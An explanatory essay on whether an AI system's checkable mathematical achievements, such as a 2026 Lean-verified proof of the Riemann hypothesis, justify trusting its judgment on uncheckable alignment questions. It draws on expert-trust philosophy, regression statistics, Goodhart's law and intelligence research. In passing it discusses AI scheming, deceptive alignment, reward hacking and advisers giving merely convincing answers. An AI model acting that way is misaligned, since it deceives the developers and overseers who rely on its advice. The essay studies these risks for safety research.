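# Transferring credibility from verifiable domains to unverifiable ones

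## Checkable and uncheckable questions

Credibility transfer means trusting someone on questions that nobody can yet check because of their good record on questions that people can check. People often do this, as when newspapers ask Nobel laureates in physics about economics or patients ask good surgeons about diet. Progress in AI has made this habit matter more in practice. In November 2026 the AI model Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. People who want to keep much stronger AI systems safe can ask the same model what it thinks of their plans. How much should the proof increase their trust in its answer?

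Such plans belong to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment questions are checkable (or verifiable), meaning that a proof, test or experiment can settle them soon enough to matter. Others are uncheckable (or unverifiable), meaning that for now people can only weigh arguments about them. Because both definitions depend on time, a forecast about 2040 is uncheckable for someone who has to act on it next year, even though it will be easy to check in 2040.

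### A proof and a safety plan

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published no paper in English. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages when written out, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

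Nobody could read that much in a day and vouch for it, but the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, were able to certify the proof on 21 November without doing so. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their joint statement on the Lean community blog, describes four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the raw proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not affect.

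This procedure requires almost no trust in whoever produced the proof. The certificate would be worth just as much if Alpöge and Claude had acted in bad faith. The procedure doesn't require understanding the proof either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short and many specialists can inspect it.

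Suppose a developer plans to keep future AI systems safe by having today's models supervise the next generation, which then supervises the one after it. The developer wants to know whether this will still work when the newest systems are better than any person at science and persuasion. The plan can be tested on existing models, but the question is about a system that does not exist yet, and building that system to find out is the step the plan is supposed to make safe. So people look for flaws in the plan and argue about it, and well-informed people reach different conclusions.

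Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar distinction when the proof came out. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expected the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he included making AI better at making AI in that category. If he is right, AI systems could get much better at building stronger AI systems while their judgment about whether those systems are safe improves slowly, or by an amount nobody can measure.

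Claude also shares the credit for the proof with Alpöge. In an account summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting from an easier version of the problem and steering the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The choice of where to look therefore came at least partly from a person, and that choice is closer than the checked steps to the judgment people would want from an adviser on alignment.

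### Where alignment research falls

Alignment research contains both checkable and uncheckable questions. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it.

In what he calls "number go up" domains, researchers have a clear metric to improve. His standard example is the loss that measures how well a language model predicts internet text. Some alignment research works the same way. Researchers can measure how often a model flatters users, or how often it gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended (reward hacking), and then try to reduce the rate.

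Normal science has fuzzier standards. A biologist reading a colleague's paper asks whether the experiment was good, how to interpret the result, whether that interpretation fits the other data and what it predicts. Carlsmith still thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work, with clear progress and a lot of consensus among experts. He credits empirical feedback and formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he notes that work is harder to judge in fields where these are limited. For instance, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard, including experiments on how models behave and studies of their internal workings.

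Conceptual research is work that people judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it, with no later result to show whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates. He considers the human record of evaluating such work pretty weak, because disagreement in these fields is widespread and persistent. Alignment research also includes conceptual work, such as threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to do serious harm), overall strategies, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and proposed approaches that nobody can test yet. One of his examples is a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to make AI safer through debate between AI systems.

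Uncheckable questions can become checkable. For years researchers could only argue about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. They can now test some hypotheses about it on real models. An abstract theory is also not conceptual in this sense if it yields predictions. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could check it against observation. A question is checkable if the evidence comes before someone has to rely on the answer.

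Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment work that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He gives the sceptics' case by asking how much untestable theory went into learning to build rockets or nuclear reactors. His working assumption is that getting all the way to safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will take a good deal of conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. Even then, someone has to combine many experimental results into one accurate estimate of the risk, which he accepts is partly a conceptual task. So a small uncheckable share of the work could still decide whether a developer goes ahead.

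### Judging the work and judging its source

Output-focused evaluation examines a piece of work, and process-focused evaluation examines whoever or whatever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can go through its contents or ask about the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two kinds, but the Lean checks are about as purely output-focused as evaluation gets. The less well people can judge the work itself, the more they have to rely on what they know about its source.

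Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of AI systems as a problem of generalisation. People can see how a system performs where they are good at judging its output, and they want to predict how it will perform where they are not. Credibility transfer is a case of this in which the evidence about the source is earlier work that passed a check. Researchers can gather other evidence by looking inside a model or studying how its behaviour changes between settings. They might also train a model to imitate a researcher they already trust, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, and investigate whether it still acts like Bob on work they cannot evaluate directly.

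Carlsmith considers the objection that none of this is necessary, because if human researchers can solve alignment on their own, they must be able to recognise a good solution, including one from an AI system. He answers that this shows at most that researchers can evaluate the work of other humans. They usually have good grounds to think that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please the reader, and they have less evidence of this for AI systems. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so even their ability to evaluate each other's work is shaky. AI help with reviewing can extend that ability, but perhaps not very far. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowdworkers could evaluate a new piece of string theory by splitting the job into small tasks and listening to AI systems debate it. His answer seems right. If human review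 works because reviewers know the source, then understanding AI systems better would make their work somewhat easier to evaluate.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman put the question in its modern form in *Experts* (2001). He considers a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but has no opinion worth relying on in their field. He asks whether the novice can choose on good grounds while remaining a novice.

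Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how each did on eyesight tests, without needing any opinion about who did it.

For intellectual experts, the closest thing to an eye test is a track record. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* retraces Goldman's argument for relying on track records. A novice listening to two climatologists cannot evaluate their studies or their criticisms of each other. Having a reply to every point is some evidence of expertise, but it is imperfect because people can be good at rhetoric without being good at climatology. The most promising guide is how often each climatologist has been right in the past.

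Goldman argues that a layperson can judge an expert's record because some statements begin as esoteric, so that only experts can assess them, and later become exoteric, so that a layperson can too. His example is a repairman who gives a diagnosis in jargon. The customer cannot evaluate the diagnosis, but can see afterwards that the machine works. Nguyen finds this a little narrow. Anyone can understand "It's going to rain tomorrow", but nobody can verify it until tomorrow. Other good tests involve no statement at all. You can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. The Riemann proof fits Goldman's pattern well. Almost nobody can assess 17 million lines of Lean by reading them, but anyone can understand that independent checkers all accepted them.

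Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who holds more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, within that domain than the vast majority of people do, and who can use them to answer new questions in it. A good record in a domain therefore supports trust on new questions from the same domain. Trusting a number theorist, or a model that is good at number theory, on alignment strategy is a further step that the definition does not justify.

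Nguyen sorts whole fields by whether outsiders can test them. He calls a field obvious when an average adult can see that its results succeed. The results can be those of an entire profession. Passengers cannot assess what an aeronautical engineer says about a wing, but planes rarely fall down, so they have reason to trust the profession and its licences. Obviousness comes in degrees, since checking up on an accountant may take some algebra. In a subtle field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's candidates include particle physics, abstract expressionist painting and number theory. He admits that he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Software can now check proofs written in Lean for him, so how obvious a field is depends partly on the tools people have built.

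Outsiders who can't test for expertise in a field can still come to trust it through its links to a field where they can. For example, they can trust particle physics because nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" only if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field with such a test. Only experts can then identify the experts. His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third.

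Nguyen argues, against philosophers who consider it useless, that expert advice can help on an island, because people with moderately good judgment can pick good advisers there and learn from them. But people who begin with bad judgment will tend to pick bad advisers, who reinforce their mistakes. This can happen to someone who is neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber.

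Conceptual alignment research clearly has no test that outsiders can use. It is less clear whether it also lacks links to other fields, because it borders on experimental work whose results outsiders can partly see. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive swamp" if its tests and links exist but are so difficult or obscure that for a time it behaves like an island. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which is a good comparison for alignment too, because outsiders did eventually get a test, but only through great damage.

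Credibility transfer is appealing because a record of proofs does not depend on anyone's opinions about alignment. A developer who instead picks an AI adviser because its opinions on alignment sound sensible is relying on their own opinions to choose, and so risks an echo chamber. However, the link between the proofs and the advice is weak, because all that connects them is that they come from the same system. Reactors would not work if particle physics were badly wrong, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would stand even if everything Claude said about alignment were nonsense.

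### Why the question is pressing

How soon people need an answer depends on how soon they hand safety work over to AI systems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a full handover, which he calls deference, where AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, manage risks from outside, and make the strategic decisions. He expects avoiding deference to become increasingly uncompetitive as systems improve, and expects sufficiently capable systems to be beyond human control anyway. He would much prefer more time to prepare, but if developers are in a great hurry, he thinks deferring to systems only just capable enough for the job is likely to be the best strategy left.

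Greenblatt argues that deferring to AI systems will go well only if they are not scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them) and are aligned and effective on the key tasks. To be effective, they need what he calls wisdom, which includes "good epistemics even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops". They must also be competent at messy, conceptually confusing work that is hard to check. He expects AI companies to fix most failures on short, easily verified tasks because customers will notice them. Failures on hard-to-check work are less visible in ordinary use, so companies face less commercial pressure to fix them.

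Testing for such wisdom directly is hard. Greenblatt wants to know how systems behave on tasks whose results people could not have checked, under conditions that nobody can try even once. A real project might run for months, with thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies of a model working in parallel. Some of the actions that matter most, such as building a smarter AI system, are too risky to try as a test. He thinks developers can learn a decent amount from studying behaviour, though not enough for a high level of assurance, and that the effort will probably be "a huge mess" if they have only a few months.

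He does not ask for perfect judgment, however. The first systems could help improve the alignment and wisdom of their successors, so a good enough start might lead to something better with each generation. He is fairly confident that some effect of this sort is real, but unsure how it works or how easily developers can reach the starting point. He would probably settle for starting with the judgment of thoughtful human safety researchers, who disagree with one another a great deal. This makes the target easier to reach, but people would still have to trust the systems, because improving successors is itself open-ended work that people cannot check effectively.

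Goldman's juror wants a witness who has good eyesight, was at the scene and tells the truth. Transferring credibility relies on three parallel assumptions. The first is that the two fields draw on a shared ability, so that skill at proofs is evidence of skill at strategy, as an eye test is evidence of how well a witness could see. In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander proposed, half in jest, finding the economists who had believed that humans settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever they recommend. He argued that if reasoning ability exists, people who can sift claims about archaeology should be able to sift claims about economic data. The second assumption is that the adviser knows enough about the new field, which corresponds to having been at the scene. A brilliant reasoner who knows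 little about how AI systems learn can argue flawlessly from false premises. The third is honest effort, meaning that the adviser looks for the right answer even where nobody would catch a merely convincing one. The Lean community did not need this last assumption for the Riemann proof, and even took precautions against sabotage. Nobody has a comparable safeguard for advice on a safety plan.

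## How much a record in one field should count in another

If skill at proofs and good judgment about strategy draw on a shared ability, and an adviser is honest and well informed, a strong record in mathematics should raise people's estimate of the adviser's judgment. The size of the increase depends mostly on the correlation between the two skills and can be calculated with school mathematics.

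### The formula and a worked example

The correlation, r, measures how closely people's scores in mathematics track their scores on judgment about uncheckable questions. To calculate it for a large group, we first convert both sets of scores to standard units by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An average person now scores 0, and someone who scores 2 is ahead of about 98% of the group. We then multiply each person's two scores together and average the results to get r. It is 1 if everyone has the same standardized score on both skills, and 0 if a score on one is no guide to the other.

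For someone who scores m in mathematics, the best estimate of their judgment is r × m. Their actual judgment will differ from that estimate, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Take a person who is 4 units above average in mathematics, a level that about 1 person in 32,000 reaches:

| Correlation r | Expected judgment | Spread around it | Chance that judgment is at least 3 | Chance that judgment is below average |
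|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 39% | under 0.01% |

In the middle row, a judgment score of 3 is 1 unit above the expected 2.0, or 1.15 times the spread of 0.87. About 12% of the area under a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies beyond that point.

The estimate is always closer to average than the score it comes from, unless r is 1. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed it in the 1880s, when he found that the children of very tall parents were usually tall but shorter than their parents. It happens because a very high score usually comes from several things going well at once, and only some of them carry over.

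Only about 1 person in 740 has a judgment score of 3 or more, so even with r = 0.3 the mathematician is about 22 times as likely as a random person to reach that level. The mathematical record is therefore useful evidence about their judgment. But their judgment is very unlikely to be as exceptional as their mathematics. Even with r = 0.7, the chance that it also reaches 4 is about 5%.

Under the formula, a weaker record in a field close to the question can be better evidence than a stronger record in a distant field. An adviser who scores 4 in a distant field, where r is 0.3, has an expected judgment of 1.2, while one who scores 2 in a closer field, where r is 0.7, has an expected judgment of 1.4.

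Psychologists find positive correlations between most pairs of mental tests, but nobody has measured r for judgment on uncheckable questions, so the three values in the table are only examples. The percentages also assume that the two scores are jointly normal. That assumption is weakest at the extremes, where people want to use it. A study of 1,000 people would probably include nobody who scores 4, so researchers would estimate r almost entirely from people between −2 and 2 and then extrapolate far beyond that range.

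A small change among the top scorers can make such an extension badly wrong. Suppose r is 0.5, and then one person in 1,000 gets intensive coaching that raises their mathematics score to 4 and leaves their judgment average. The correlation across the whole group falls only from 0.500 to 0.496, a difference no ordinary study would detect. But among people who score 4 or more, the coached outnumber everyone else by about 30 to 1, so the expected judgment of someone at that level falls from about 2 to less than 0.1.

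The formula can also understate what a score of 4 is worth. This happens if a few people have general ability far beyond what a bell curve allows for, because extreme scores in mathematics then come mostly from them. Data from ordinary people cannot be used to tell which of these cases holds.

### Why the best at one thing are seldom the best at another

Even a strong correlation between two traits does not mean that the same person will rank first in both. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are equally weighted, independent and normally distributed. In this model, more intelligence always makes a person richer, yet the very smartest people would not be expected to be the very richest.

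Far more people are just below the top of any one list than at the top, and some of them also score high on the other trait. For every person who scores 4 or more on intelligence, about 43 score 3 or more. Roughly one of those 43 will also score 2 or more on conscientiousness, for a total of at least 5. The person who scores 4 on intelligence probably has about average conscientiousness, for a total of about 4.

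The same thing happens with mathematics and judgment. In a group of a million people, the best mathematician would also have the best judgment about 0.3% of the time if r were 0.5, and about 3% of the time if r were 0.7. A developer choosing among AI systems should therefore not expect the one with the best proofs to be the best adviser on alignment. But the developer may only need an adviser that meets a standard like Greenblatt's, the judgment of thoughtful human safety researchers. In that case, the useful number is the chance of clearing the threshold, as in the table.

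Selection can also hide a correlation that exists. If r is 0.5 in the whole group, it is only about 0.15 among people who score 3 or more in mathematics, because they differ little from each other in mathematics but nearly as much as anyone else in judgment. Someone who has spent a career among outstanding mathematicians could reasonably conclude that mathematical talent has nothing to do with good sense. That isn't true of people in general, so they would be wrong to give a stranger's mathematical record no weight.

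### Training can raise a score without raising the shared part

Each score has two parts. The mathematics score is a shared part plus a part specific to mathematics, such as knowing many techniques for bounding a sum. The judgment score is the same shared part plus a part specific to judgment, such as a sense of which considerations an argument has left out. If the specific parts are independent of each other and of the shared part, r is the fraction of the variation in each score that comes from the shared part. With r = 0.5, a person who scores 4 in mathematics gets an average of 2 units from the shared part and 2 from the specific part, and only the shared part helps their judgment.

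If an AI system scores 0, the average, in both mathematics and judgment, training might raise its mathematics score to 4. Its judgment would also rise to 4 if the training raised only the shared part, but would stay at 0 if the training raised only the part specific to mathematics. The formula with r = 0.5 gives a judgment score of 2, but r describes how people differ from one another, and the training could have had either effect.

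Schoolchildren with large vocabularies tend to be good readers, because reading a lot improves both vocabulary and reading ability. But a pupil who spends a month memorising word lists will do better on a vocabulary test and read about as well as before, so the test is no longer a good guide to how well that pupil reads.

Companies often train AI systems by rewarding answers that an automatic checker finds correct. This training strengthens whatever helps the system pass the checker. That could include general habits, such as looking for mistakes in one's own reasoning, which would carry over to other fields, as well as techniques useful only for producing proofs. Experiments are needed to find out how much the training strengthens each. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but differences in size and training data raise most scores together, so this correlation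 doesn't show how much extra mathematics training would improve a single system in other fields.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, following work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a team less skilled than its height would suggest. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without changing the cause it shared with the goal, as the pupil with the word lists does. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down beyond it, as with the coached mathematicians. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone who knows about the measure exploits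 it for their own ends, so it bears on whether an adviser is honest.

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct, because the correction is a formula. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state it for reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score answers that no checker can grade. Suppose a reward model's score X̂ equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normal. Then the expected true quality of an answer with score x̂ is

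E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If X is the shared part and Z is the part specific to mathematics, both with an average of 0, the fraction becomes r and the result is again r × m.

Gao and colleagues optimised against a reward model and used a second "gold" score as a stand-in for true quality. As they optimised harder, the gold score rose and then fell. Simple noise in the reward model would have made the gains smaller than its scores suggested, but higher scores would still have meant better answers. They concluded that either the noise did not fit the assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect was at work. For credibility transfer, this means that discounting a system's mathematics score may not be enough, because past some point more training on the checkable score could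 make its judgment worse.

Later theoretical work shows that how well a high score indicates true value depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models a score as a true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, meaning that extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the expected true value of whatever passes falls back to the plain average as the required score rises, so the highest scores carry no information about true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that as people select for higher scores, the link between measure and goal fades only slowly when errors are normally distributed, but can turn negative when errors follow a power law, which makes huge values much more common.

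Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the error depends on the goal, and the goal is lowest where the measure is highest. In that case, errors with lighter tails make the damage worse. Training on proofs might create such a dependence if rewarding definite answers also made a system overconfident on questions that have no definite answer. These are theorems about chosen distributions, and nobody knows which of those distributions, if any, resembles mathematics and judgment in a real AI system. But the theorems show that a very high score can mislead even when moderately high scores have been a good guide.

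### A producer and a checker

Most of what people see of an AI system's mathematical record has been filtered. A wrong proof that a checker rejects never reaches the public. The reliability of the published proofs therefore depends on the checker as well as the system, and the checker can't filter answers to uncheckable questions.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good example because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that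 the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts report progress on about 9% of them.

Full solutions were rarer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, with special cases solved in another 27%. Full solutions were therefore about 6% of the problems attempted. The paper calls the overall rate "insanely impressive", and it is, since these were open problems.

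Suppose, for illustration, that the model had written a finished proof for every problem and that 9% of these proofs were correct. Suppose also that a checker accepts every correct proof and a given share of the incorrect ones. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that is correct half the time.

| Wrong proofs that the checker accepts | Accepted proofs that are right, if the model is right 9% of the time | Accepted proofs that are right, if the model is right 50% of the time |
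|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect checker) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 66% | 95% |
| 100% (no checker) | 9% | 50% |

Of every 1,000 proofs, 90 are right and 910 are wrong. The checker accepts all 90 right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, or about 45, so about 66% of the accepted proofs (90 of roughly 135) are right.

The 9% in this example is not a measured error rate, because the model may have written nothing or reported that it had failed on many of the other 3,600 or so problems, and neither counts as a wrong answer. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not one either, since the number of withdrawals depends on how closely people had read the papers by then.

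If a perfect checker screens a model's proofs before publication, every published proof is correct whether the model is right 9% of the time or 50%. Someone who sees only those proofs therefore cannot tell how often the model is right. For anyone deciding whether to trust the model where there is no checker, the number of attempts is at least as informative as the number of successes. A low success rate on famous open problems is not a sign of poor judgment, though. An adviser who tries 4,000 very hard questions, answers 372 and says they couldn't solve the rest would be excellent, but it would be dangerous if they gave equally confident answers to all 4,000.

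It is unclear from the release which of these the model resembles. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The rest had no published computer check, yet only three of them had been withdrawn five weeks after the release, and none of the papers with Lean code had. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. So something probably separated good proofs from bad ones quite well without a public Lean certificate. If the model did this by recognising its own failures, it has an ability that an adviser on uncheckable questions badly needs. The result is weaker evidence about the model if OpenAI's staff or an unpublished checker did it.

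OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how it found the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected to this the day after the release. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had written its proofs in one go or worked back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might rely on "a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". His complaint that nobody knew the failure rate goes too far, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted. But his question about Lean matters for credibility transfer, because a model that finds proofs by trying things until Lean accepts one may be poor at judging proofs without it.

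An earlier test came closer to showing what a model does without an automatic checker. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after expert feedback OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely correct, and that experts had found an error in one it had been confident about. That is a respectable score, but such a confident mistake would do harm in a field where no expert could catch it. Ten problems are too few to estimate a rate, and people sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments. OpenAI's models have also improved a great deal since then.

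Even with Lean, as with the Riemann proof, someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the formula fails when every term is 0. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to expect that the remaining checks will fail. But until someone does them, a reader who takes "checked in Lean" to cover every headline result is trusting some claims that Lean has not checked.

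### Estimating the correlation when one score is missing

Computing r requires both scores for each person or system. Uncheckable questions have no judgment score, so nobody can compute r directly. Researchers can instead use agreement with experts or questions that later get an answer.

To use expert agreement as a measure of judgment, researchers ask specialists to rate people's answers and then correlate the ratings with mathematics scores. If errors in the ratings are unrelated to mathematical skill, the observed correlation equals r multiplied by q, where r is the correlation between mathematics scores and true judgment, and q is the correlation between the ratings and true judgment. An observed correlation of 0.3 would mean that r is 0.5 if q is 0.6, but only 0.33 if q is 0.9. Nobody knows q, because the experts' judgment on these questions can't be checked either.

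The errors may also be related to mathematical skill. Specialists who admire mathematicians may rate their answers too generously, which would raise the observed correlation even if r were 0. Companies train AI systems partly on human ratings, so a system could agree with experts because it has learned what experts like to read.

Later resolution tests judgment without relying on experts. Researchers collect answers while a question is still uncheckable, wait until evidence settles it, and then score the answers. Predictions about deceptive alignment made before anyone could test for it on real models would be suitable. The method scores judgment against evidence, but only on questions that get settled, which may be easier or more concrete than those that never do. It is also slow, and by the time a question is settled, developers may be relying on much newer systems that reached their scores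 through different training.

There are also few AI systems to compare. If researchers had both scores for 20 systems and found a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. A system 4 units above average in mathematics would then have an expected judgment score between 0.3 and 3.1 units above average, a range that covers nearly everything from an ordinary adviser to an outstanding one. The real uncertainty is larger, because systems that come from the same few companies and are trained on much the same text are not 20 independent cases. Since the two substitutes go wrong for different reasons, similar estimates from both would deserve more weight than an estimate from either one alone.

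## What carries over between fields in people

Nobody has measured how closely mathematical skill correlates with judgment on uncheckable questions. But in more than a century of studying other skills, psychologists have found that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that practising one task does little to improve performance on a very different one. A mathematician's record is therefore better evidence of the ability they brought to mathematics than of anything mathematics has taught them about other subjects.

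### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general ability, and found the same pattern in all of them. In each study, a single component, which psychologists call the general factor, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores. The rest came from skill at a type of test (such as memory tests), skill at the individual test, and luck on the day.

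Two tests that share only the general factor would have a correlation of about 0.4, which is a reasonable first guess for r between mathematics and an unfamiliar mental skill. A strong mathematical record is then substantial evidence of ability in the other skill. By the formula r × m, someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics would have an expected score 1.6 standard deviations above average in the other skill, higher than about 95% of people.

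Researchers still do not know what produces the general factor. It could be a single capacity that every mental task draws on. But Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed that the same correlations could appear without any such capacity, as long as each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. If Thomson was right, a mathematician's advantage on a new task depends on how many abilities that task shares with mathematics. Almost all the tests also have an answer key, so the general factor describes how checkable skills correlate. We cannot tell from test scores alone whether judgment about a safety plan correlates with those skills.

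The general factor may also be weaker among very able people, who are the ones developers would want to consult. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning. The general component accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. This pattern is disputed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little more than half of the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed it. Even if the pattern is real, a drop of that size would hardly change r. Ability also continues to matter at high levels, contrary to a popular belief that *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* classifies as fiction.

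### Ability and performance at work

Jobs are a better comparison than tests, because much of the work has no answer key and supervisors have to judge it as a whole. Psychologists call the correlation between scores on a hiring test and later job performance the test's validity. For many years the standard figure for general mental ability was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined that figure in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) and arrived at 0.31.

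The 0.51 came from studies in which the US Employment Service gave workers an aptitude test and asked their supervisors to rate them. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between scores and ratings was only 0.28, which John Hunter corrected twice. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, so he divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60, his estimate of the agreement between two supervisors rating the same worker, to get 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction, which lowers the correlation because employers hire the better applicants and so employees' scores vary less. Hunter assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, which raised the estimate to 0.51.

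Sackett and colleagues accepted the correction for noisy ratings but rejected the one for range restriction. The employers in these studies had not seen the test scores when they hired people, so they could have narrowed the range only indirectly, by hiring on some other basis that correlated with the scores. For the narrowing to be as large as Hunter assumed, that correlation would have had to be 0.80 or more. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between ability and other hiring methods were around 0.50. Without that correction, they took a weighted average that included jobs of every complexity, newer American data and two European meta-analyses.

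The estimate is lower still for recent jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and gives an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. One suggested explanation is that modern work involves more teamwork and less manufacturing, so supervisors now rate people partly on qualities that ability tests do not measure.

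The table applies r × m to someone whose ability is 2 units above average, a level that about 1 person in 44 reaches.

| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Expected performance | Chance of being an above-average performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 1998 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Recalculated, mostly from 20th-century data | 0.31 | 0.6 | 74% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 0.4 | 67% |

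Someone chosen at random has a 50% chance of being an above-average employee, so even the lowest estimate is useful to an employer who has nothing else to go on. But by that estimate, a very able person still has a 1 in 3 chance of being a below-average employee.

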